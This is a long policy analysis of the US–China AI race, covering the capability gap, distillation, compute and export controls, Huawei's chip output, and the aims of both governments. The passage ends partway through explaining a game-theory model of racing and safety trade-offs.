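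Distillation also makes China's lag harder to interpret. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's homegrown capability from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. They ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down to work on safety. If China learns mainly from the outputs of American models, it would soon have to slow down as well, but if it relies on its own research, it would catch up. Governments can't determine which is the case from the size of the current lag.

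### Open release and published research

Even if distillation stopped, the knowledge would still spread. By Edwards and Emberson's figure, anyone with enough hardware can run a model close to what only a few companies had four months earlier. Developers can also learn more from an open-weight model than from a closed one, because they can copy the probability it gives to every possible next word as well as its final answer. Most of the leading open models are currently Chinese, so this helps Chinese developers learn from each other more than from Americans, though American companies can study the models too.

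Followers also gain from seeing which methods work, as they did with OpenAI's first reasoning model. scaling01 found that Moonshot's and Z.ai's scores on the Artificial Analysis index have at times risen faster than any American company's, even after he corrected for the index's 100-point ceiling. He suspects distillation is the reason, but says the advantage of following, training aimed at popular benchmarks, or luck in which companies he picked could also explain it.

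Chinese models have also begun to help with AI research. K3 matched Fable 5 on a test of writing kernels, the low-level programs that determine how fast a chip runs a model. Moonshot says K3 also wrote a compact compiler, a tool that turns such programs into instructions for the chip. Those who expect a lead to compound believe that AI speeds up AI research. If it does, the leader won't be the only one to benefit.

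### Does the lead last?

Every model at the frontier of Epoch's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Over the same period, Chinese developers matched each American level within 14 months, and sometimes within four. The United States has therefore stayed ahead overall, but has not been alone in having any particular capability for long.

The gap has both narrowed and widened since 2023. SCSP estimates from Epoch's chart that it fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to about 9 by that November. K3 brought it down to about 5. Extrapolating from the first two figures would have suggested that China would soon take the lead.

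Forecasts are no better now, and whether they show the lead disappearing or growing depends on the index used. When scaling01 extended the trends on the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models were projected to overtake American ones in late 2027. On Epoch's index they never did, and Anthropic's lead grew because it was gaining 25 points a year, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot.

This record fits a long competition better than either of the other positions. Those who reject the race description are right that leaders can't keep their knowledge to themselves, but tests of K3 contradicted claims that China had already caught up. Those who expect lasting dominance need America's lead to keep growing, and so far it has widened and narrowed. The lead may still matter a great deal for a few months in a field such as hacking, where K3 did worst. But customers often don't need the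 best model. In the month to early October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models.

The dominance argument could still become stronger, because the strictest limits on distillation and overseas computing are only weeks old. If the next flagship models from Z.ai and Moonshot are delayed until well into 2027, and the lag rises above 14 months, the maximum Epoch recorded, and stays there, American companies will have the widening lead the argument requires.

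## Computing power, chips and money

Chinese developers trail American ones by months in model capability, but by about two years in computing power. The capability gap can be smaller because training a good model takes only part of the compute that an AI industry uses.

### Three uses of compute

A developer needs chips to train each model, to run it for customers (called inference), and to test ideas for the next one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates all three uses for leading companies. Every answer takes processing power, so the number of chips limits how many people or AI agents can use a model at once. Experiments take computing power because researchers test many ideas on smaller models before committing to a large training run.

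A follower can run fewer experiments by copying methods that have worked for others. It can also release its weights and let other companies pay for much of the inference. That leaves more chips for training, which needs fewer than one might expect. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, can perform about 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). At 30% of that speed, to allow for chips waiting on data, it would reach California's threshold for a frontier model, 10^26 operations, in 24 days. A run five times as large would take four months.

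The shortage of computing power becomes obvious when demand grows. Moonshot, for example, had to turn away new subscribers to Kimi K3. The shortage also matters for the argument that a lead in AI compounds, because a developer with seven times the chips can run seven times as many experiments.

### The size of the gap

Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to measure computing power. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of the H100, a processor that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains this method, which ignores memory and software and so probably overstates what Chinese chips achieve in practice.

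Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. These shares are based on location, so China's excludes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. An Epoch AI figure from May 2025 put China's share at 15%, but it covered only large clusters of chips, so comparing the two figures doesn't show whether China's share has fallen.

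A ratio of 72 to 10 means that the United States has 7.2 times as much compute. To turn that into a time lag, suppose American compute grows by a factor *g* each year. The United States then had China's present amount *t* years ago, where

*g*^*t* = 7.2, so *t* = ln 7.2 / ln *g*

World compute has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That rate implies a lag of about 20 months. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth over the latest year at a factor of 2.6, which implies a lag of 25 months.

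The largest data centres show a similar lag. Horinger reached about 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, when its third AI building began operating. Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, had about 80,000 two years earlier, when it was the largest in the world, according to Epoch AI. By November 2026, Horinger had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 had nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

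Horinger should reach 141,000 in early 2028. But the size of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months, and if that continues, Horinger will have less than 3% of the largest site's capacity by then. A company can spread its work over several sites, so comparing single sites somewhat exaggerates China's disadvantage.

### Money

American companies also have far more to spend. *US vs China* cites Stanford's AI Index, which put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The ratio of 23 to 1 is misleading because the Chinese figure omits much of the money the state directs into AI. But even with a decade of state-led semiconductor investment added, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission put at over $150 billion, China's total would still be well below the American figure.

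The gap in construction is probably wider still. Among American companies, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Not all of it is for AI. Chinese developers also earn less from customers, which limits what they can borrow or reinvest. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together have about 10% of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

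### Washington's reversals on chips

The October 2022 controls required licences to sell China advanced chips and the equipment for making them. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that in this first version, officials relied too much on interconnect speed (how fast chips exchange data), which manufacturers could lower on paper or adjust after a sale. Officials also underestimated how much a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips. In November 2023 Washington extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, and in December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

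Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the rules. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to export that chip too, and Nvidia sold none in China in the quarter that ended in July, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The administration then let sales resume in response to China's own restrictions on exports of vital materials. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said resuming sales was necessary to restart those shipments.

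In December 2025 Donald Trump went further and agreed to sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. It limited sales to China to half the volume sold in the United States and required testing and customer checks. The chips had to pass through the United States first so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

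Chinese customs officials initially blocked the H200 chips, according to TIME, and in July an American official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August China let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. Washington had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

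Nvidia ended the arrangement itself on 17 November 2026, when its acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling H200s in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive days earlier, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of a smuggling investigation.

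### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of the compute in the country. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Trade records offer some support for the estimates, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

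Renting computing power was easier, and for a long time it was legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally train a model on American chips rented in Malaysia.

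Some Chinese companies also owned chips abroad. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce a broader Biden-era rule on chip exports, which left it unclear how export controls applied to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. Washington clarified this in guidance dated 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). An industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies before then, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*.

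The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed most of the rental route on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a total of 15,840, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

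At full speed, 760 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^26 operations, so the limit is tight enough to stop frontier training at one site. The bureau counts data centres together if they work as a single system. Companies could still run finished models on many small, separate clusters. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or videos, but inspectors may struggle to verify that use, since the same chips can train language models.

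| Route to American compute | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's Blackwell and newer chips, shipped to China | Not allowed |
| H200, shipped to China | Washington can license sales, but Nvidia has stopped making them |
| Advanced chips for Chinese subsidiaries abroad | Licence required |
| Rented compute abroad, above about 760 H100s | Licence required; existing services have until 17 February 2027 to get one |
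| Rented compute abroad, below that level | Allowed |

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

Congress may write some of this into law. Its leaders agreed to attach three chip measures to the annual defence bill, including a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell sales to China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the House had not yet voted on the bill when its text came out on 8 December.

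### What Huawei can supply

China's main alternative is Huawei, whose newest AI chip is the Ascend 950. Epoch AI finds that it has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which puts Huawei roughly four years behind. Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, Nvidia's Taiwanese supplier.

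Huawei also makes fewer chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. After adjusting for speed, that comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million, or less than 4%. Even that depends partly on foreign memory:

| Huawei's expected output in 2026 | Chips | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower type, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 |
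| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made outside China, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of this memory to run out this year. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei might produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Under very optimistic assumptions about the growth of Chinese memory production, Huawei could make between 12 and 18 million in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

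Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's at inference, which has two stages. The chip first reads the customer's whole request, which mainly takes arithmetic. It then writes the answer a fragment at a time, fetching the model's weights from memory at each step, so memory speed matters more. Huawei sells the 950PR for reading and reserves scarce HBM for the 950DT, which does the writing. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, but the B300 offers more than three times as much arithmetic.

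DeepSeek's experience shows both the weakness of Huawei's Ascend chips and their progress. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis later reported that DeepSeek still ran most of its inference on Western hardware. By December 2026, DeepSeek was using the Ascend 950 to serve a substantial part of V4.1 Flash's live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

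Training on Chinese chips is also possible, but harder. Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 of them, a claim that Tech Buzz China examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. Huawei tries to compensate by linking up to 8,192 chips into one system, while a standard Nvidia rack links 72. But Huawei's chips can't all exchange data at full speed, and the company hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well the system works.

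### Doing more with less

Chinese developers have also learned to use fewer chips. SemiAnalysis mentions two techniques: processing many customers' requests together, and using different machines to read prompts and write responses. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links chip scarcity to the popularity of efficient open-weight models from China.

If these methods let a Chinese company do the same work with half the compute, they would cut the effective gap from 7.2 times to 3.6 times. The gain would last only until American companies adopted the same methods, and Chinese developers publish many of theirs. American developers are also making their models more efficient. According to Stanford HAI, OLMo 3.1 Think, an American open model, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Efficient methods help a follower reach a given level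 with less compute, but once everyone has them, the companies with the most chips benefit most.

### Do the controls work?

Export controls have limited China's compute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping them. It calculates that if the United States exported three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's figures broadly support this. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are a third of China's compute, the country had about two million at the end of 2025, and three million H200s would more than double that. But the council overstates the gap when it adds that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. A hundred times Epoch's production estimate for 2026 would be 88 million H100-equivalents, close to what Nvidia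 may make in 2028.

The controls have done much less to hold back China's best models, which stayed within about four to eight months of the American frontier in the first half of 2026. Supporters can answer that without the controls, the gap would have been smaller or gone. Janet Egan of CNAS told TIME that limited access to chips had been "the primary constraint on China's AI progress". Moonshot has warned that without foreign compute, its major releases could come a year or more apart. This is good evidence for the supporters' view because Moonshot is itself affected by the controls.

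Huang made the commercial case against the controls, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. Nvidia stood to gain from the sales, but the argument has some merit. Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips have to use Huawei's, and they find the faults that Huawei needs to fix. Epoch AI thinks this feedback could raise the performance of Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest. Each Chinese company that adapts its code to Huawei's Ascend chips also has less reason to return to Nvidia if Washington eases the controls.

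Export controls aren't the only cause of that shift. When Washington was willing to sell H200s, Beijing kept most of them out of the mainland, presumably to protect demand for domestic chips, so selling more American chips would not necessarily have kept China dependent on them.

Weak enforcement makes the controls harder to judge. US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but in November 2026 the treasury secretary complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Megaspeed's purchases. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that Trump suggested Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Until last month, the controls on China had large gaps. If the rental rule holds and Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory runs out as expected, 2027 will be the first real test of how far Chinese developers can get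 on their own chips.

### Electricity

China's strongest advantage is electricity, of which it generates more than twice as much as the United States. A national programme called "East Data, West Computing" directs data centres to its western regions. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 633 large data centres in 2023, though most were not built for AI.

Huawei's chips use up some of that advantage. Horinger needs 170 megawatts for its 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a world total of just over 10 gigawatts for 15 million, or about 0.7 kilowatts each. This rough comparison suggests that Huawei's chips need about three times as much power for the same work. Epoch AI's projection shows no improvement for a Horinger building that will use the Ascend 950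 and is due to open in early 2028.

China can use electricity inefficiently because it has so few chips to power. At Horinger's rate of power use, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts. Cheap electricity lowers the cost of running those chips but can't make up for the shortage.

A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a forum post about Huawei's systems, thinks China could overtake the United States in compute after 2030 if it has learned to make advanced lithography machines and American companies are running short of power. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to make such machines before 2030 but doesn't rule it out afterwards. In Epoch AI's most optimistic case, the chips Huawei makes in 2030 would need 25 to 38 gigawatts at Horinger's rate. China could probably connect that much new demand faster than the United States could.

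## What the Chinese and American governments are aiming for

Because China is short of chips, its government's interest in practical uses of AI can be explained in two ways. The government may think wide use matters more than having the best model. Or it may want the best model but lack the chips to pursue it, in which case it would change course once it had enough.

### China's policy documents

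On 25 April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's roughly two dozen top leaders, that China had to "win superiority in the field of AI". According to the state news agency Xinhua's summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he said this would take better basic theory, Chinese high-end chips and software, and a strong focus on applications. He told officials to face "disparities" head-on, presumably those with the United States. He also warned of "unprecedented risks" and asked for systems to monitor the technology and respond to emergencies. The summary doesn't mention AGI or large language models.

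Four months later the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its AI Plus policy, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). Its numerical targets all concern the use of AI. Smart devices and AI agents should reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The smart devices include AI-equipped phones, computers and cars, so China could make much of the progress toward these targets as people replace their old phones. The policy also supports AI chips, very large computing clusters and open-source models, and encourages universities to give students course credit for open-source work. AGI is not among its targets or research priorities.

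The five-year plan that China's legislature adopted in March 2026 barely mentions AGI. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, officials promise to encourage AI agents, robots and several other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The plan also lists a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" among its goals, but under brain science, beside research into brain diseases. The entry for AI covers chips, software and algorithms.

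Specialists disagree about the significance of the mention of AGI in China's 15th Five-Year Plan. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. In DigiChina's expert forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Johanna Costigan points out that the Chinese term translates as "general-purpose" AI, which need not imply a machine with human-like intelligence. She also notes that the government's 2026 work report left the term out. AGI is probably not an urgent aim, since it appears in the five-year plan but not in the one-year plan.

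The plan's language on chips is urgent. Officials promise "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits, machine tools and other technologies that China has trouble making or buying. The plan also mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in its 2021 predecessor, according to a count by Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank. Yet Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

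Charles Sun of Yale told the DigiChina forum that China's finance ministry had proposed a 20% discount for domestic products when officials compare bids for government contracts. A Chinese bid of 120 yuan would then count as 96 and beat a foreign bid of 100. Subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI processors. Another contributor, Paul Triolo, reported that some large Chinese banks aimed to increase lending to innovative firms by around 30%.

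Most of this support helps Chinese chipmakers and companies that use AI, and none of it depends on reaching AGI. But the same chips and data centres could be used to train a frontier model. The plan also requires feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which would be useful for training one.

### The case that Beijing is not racing to AGI

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, who found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project in 2025, offered an explanation in The Wire China. They reported that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent and saw today's methods as a promising step that would probably not be enough. The leadership mainly wanted AI to help China move away from growth based on cheap exports. When Chinese models caught up with some Western ones in 2024, the government put more effort into adoption instead of picking a company to build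 AGI.

Kulacki (2025) reports in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* that a Chinese academic gave much the same account at a meeting in Tokyo in December 2025. The academic said that some people in China were interested in AGI but that the idea was not driving Party policy. This is weak evidence because it comes from one unnamed speaker at a meeting meant to encourage cooperation.

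The career incentives of Chinese officials are more persuasive. After visiting the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Alvin Graylin reported that regional leaders are assessed on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). A mayor with those targets has much more reason to help a robot factory than to spend the city's money on a laboratory that may take ten years to produce anything.

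Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese companies are competing on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. One way to make a model more efficient is quantization, which stores its numerical weights with less precision. Using 8 bits per weight instead of 16 halves their memory use, and Moonshot has built a reasoning model that runs in 4 bits. In physical products, ByteDance and ZTE have launched a phone whose assistant can operate other apps by itself, and several Chinese companies run robotaxis.

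But Brookings also attributes much of this to a lack of chips and money, so it is poor evidence of what anyone in China ultimately wants. Moonshot would need efficient models whether it hoped to build AGI or a better office assistant.

Beijing's decision to keep most H200 chips off the mainland is better evidence of its aims, because it put Chinese developers at some disadvantage. A government that expected AGI within two years, and thought the winner would dominate the world, would surely have wanted every chip it could get. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Chinese companies could still use the chips abroad, and a government preparing for a longer race might accept a delay to protect its own chipmakers.

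### Chinese companies that do want AGI

Brookings names Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, as exceptions to its account. When DeepSeek first took outside investment, in 2026, Liang contributed about 20 billion yuan of his own money, nearly half of the total, according to the South China Morning Post. He told investors that AGI and basic research would come before short-term profit.

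The terms gave most investors little control. The Decoder (2026) reports that they had to put their money into a partnership managed by Liang and leave it there for five years, without voting rights. China's state-backed AI fund was the only outside investor to invest directly and receive voting rights. Graylin describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned and says its valuation is based partly on an expectation that the state will support it.

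The Chinese state now owns part of DeepSeek, whose founder says he is trying to build AGI. That is harder to dismiss than half a sentence in a five-year plan, and it happened after Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote. Still, officials may have wanted the stake to monitor a famous company or to help it survive. No public record shows the fund directing DeepSeek's research.

Graylin and colleagues also report that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Graylin contrasts this with some American discussions, which describe AGI as a conscious or godlike machine. But AI that could do nearly all human intellectual work would also meet the usual American definition of AGI, so a Chinese developer could describe its goal in more modest terms than OpenAI and still be pursuing the same thing.

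### Beijing after Mythos

In 2026, Chinese officials feared that someone might use Anthropic's Mythos, a model capable of hacking, against their country, according to a report from unnamed sources relayed in OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*.

Chinese officials also began to consider controlling the country's own models. Reuters reported in July that they had spent a month talking to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced ones. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) says the Commerce Ministry was reportedly leading the talks. Trivium thinks Beijing wanted control equivalent to Washington's over Mythos.

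However, laboratory leaders in Shanghai told Graylin that nobody in government was pressing them to stop releasing their models' weights. He suggests that officials may not have told them yet, the government may have been divided, or it may have had a narrower restriction in mind. Moonshot released Kimi K3 that same month without visible interference.

Xi gave the opening speech at the Shanghai conference on 17 July, the first time he had done so in its nine-year history. In *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, Ma (2026) took his presence as a sign that Beijing was raising AI from a technology priority to a pillar of its geopolitical strategy. The speech was mostly about openness, sharing the benefits with poorer countries, and keeping AI under human control.

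Loke, who contributed to the report with Graylin, believes the commitment to openness is real and long-term. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, one writer is more cynical. He compares the speech to the one Xi gave at Davos in 2017, when Xi presented China as a counterweight to American tariffs. China later used economic pressure against South Korea, Japan and Australia. He doubts that Xi would give away a model that could match America's best at hacking.

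Chinese companies responded to Mythos by trying to match it. Semafor's *China's AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026) reports that ByteDance was developing a rival, and a co-founder of Z.ai predicted in June that China would have an equally good model by the end of the year. The government's known response focused mostly on security and control. But a government that fears AI hacking has an obvious motive to want a model that can do it, so Beijing's interest in frontier AI may grow fastest in this area.

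### The limits of reading Beijing from outside

There is very little evidence of what Beijing wants from AI. Xi seldom speaks about the subject at length, and ChinaTalk calls the summary of his Politburo remarks one of "precious few utterances" on it directly from him.

Experts have drawn opposite conclusions from that summary. In DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little it differed from older Party statements. She noted that the invited lecturer came from an earlier generation of machine learning and worked on computer vision. Loke took the remarks to mean that China hoped to win through adoption. Triolo read the passage on chips as a response to an existential threat and concluded that it was "game on for AI supremacy". Costigan thought Chinese policymakers tacitly favoured AGI so long as it was useful and reasonably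 safe.

Published plans are also a poor guide to whether a secret programme exists. The analysis firm Janes reports that the five-year plan makes "intelligentised" warfare a priority for the Chinese armed forces, but a public plan is very unlikely to name the models the army hopes to use.

Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk points to "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the programme that produced China's nuclear weapons and first satellite. Some of its researchers could not talk about their work for decades. She thinks a frontier model would be easier to hide than a mine or a factory, because satellite images can show a data centre but not which chips it contains or how heavily they are used. The researchers may be harder to hide, because China's leading AI researchers form a small, close-knit circle, many with experience abroad, and their colleagues would notice if several dropped out of sight.

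Zhang and three colleagues put the chance that China's first Mythos-level model would be kept secret within laboratories and ministries at 10%, 15%, 20% and 45%. All four follow Chinese AI professionally, so the range of their estimates gives a fair idea of how uncertain this is.

To spread AI through hospitals, factories and local government, Beijing has to tell millions of officials and managers what it wants, so there is plenty of evidence for that aim. A secret AGI project would need the cooperation of far fewer people. The published documents therefore show that adoption is a real priority, but they can't rule out that Beijing is also pursuing something else.

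### What Washington says and does

American officials are much more open than Chinese officials about wanting to win. The White House's AI Action Plan aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Chorzempa compared it with China's five-year plan and found more similarities than he might have expected. Both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, want faster development and wider use, and support open models. The Chinese planners also write of storming "heavily fortified positions". He found the largest difference in the role of the state. Washington mainly wants to remove obstacles for companies, while Beijing wants to provide chips, computing networks and data.

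In the United States, companies pay for the chips and decide which models to build. Their leaders talk about AGI far more than the government does. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke observed in 2025 that the Trump administration seemed more sceptical of AGI than its predecessor, and more interested in keeping American technology dominant around the world.

The administration's conduct mostly fits that description. Its AI exports programme and its willingness to let Nvidia sell H200s to China are reasonable policies for a government that wants market share and revenue, but they would be very strange if it expected the next year or two of AI development to determine who runs the world.

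In 2026 the US government began to intervene more directly in what AI companies did. Early in the year the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. The government wanted a say over how the armed forces could use the technology, and was prepared to damage one of the country's best developers to get it. It would have had little reason to do so if its only concern had been to stay ahead of China.

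Mythos led the administration to intervene in a different way. In June it issued an executive order on testing frontier models before release and temporarily barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. ChinaTalk quotes a description of the resulting system as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime for frontier models". This is in tension with the administration's promises of light regulation, because testing can delay a release and so shorten America's lead.

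On 29 September Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI), a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) gives the first deadlines: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

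The accord gives the government some influence over companies it neither owns nor funds, but its commitments depend on the companies' cooperation. Its effect will depend on what the auditors can see and what happens when they find a problem.

Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that, days before the accord, Trump had agreed with Xi to hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, soon wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme of control". So the administration is willing to discuss AI incidents with China, but not to let anyone else decide what American companies may build.

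### How far "racing" describes each state

The Chinese government is racing to end its reliance on American chips, as its urgent language and large subsidies indicate. It is also pushing hard to spread AI through the economy, though this is less clearly a race because it has no obvious endpoint. Judging by the public evidence, the government is not racing to build AGI, but some Chinese companies are, and it has invested in one of them.

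The American government says it is in a race, but that race is mostly for markets and technological dominance. The country's AI companies are the ones racing to build AGI. The government helps them by restricting China's access to chips and making data centres easier to build, and since spring 2026 it has also tried to control what they release and to whom.

Several developments would strengthen the case that Beijing has joined the race to AGI. The clearest would be the state taking scarce chips from companies and concentrating them in one of the huge clusters now under study. Other signs would be leading researchers no longer publishing, or the state fund starting to use its votes to steer DeepSeek. A sudden willingness to import every American chip on offer would also show that Beijing had put speed ahead of self-reliance.

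The American equivalent would be federal money for a training run, or an order giving one developer priority access to the country's chips, as the congressional commission proposed in 2024. The new testing rules should provide evidence sooner, because if a dangerous American model fails its tests while a Chinese rival is close behind, the administration will have to choose between delaying the release and protecting the lead.

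## What racing does to safety and to agreements between rivals

A government may have to choose between delaying a dangerous model and protecting its lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when every competitor faces this trade-off between safety and speed at once. People who want a bigger American lead and people who want better relations with China can both find support in its results.

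### The model

In one model of the race, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and picks a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

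Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ and choosing safety *s*. The follower can do one of two things:

- **Stand aside.** The leader's AI works with probability *s*, and that is worth 1 − *e* to the follower, so the expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
- **Undercut.** To win, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its own success is worth 1, so the expected payoff is almost *s* − Δ.

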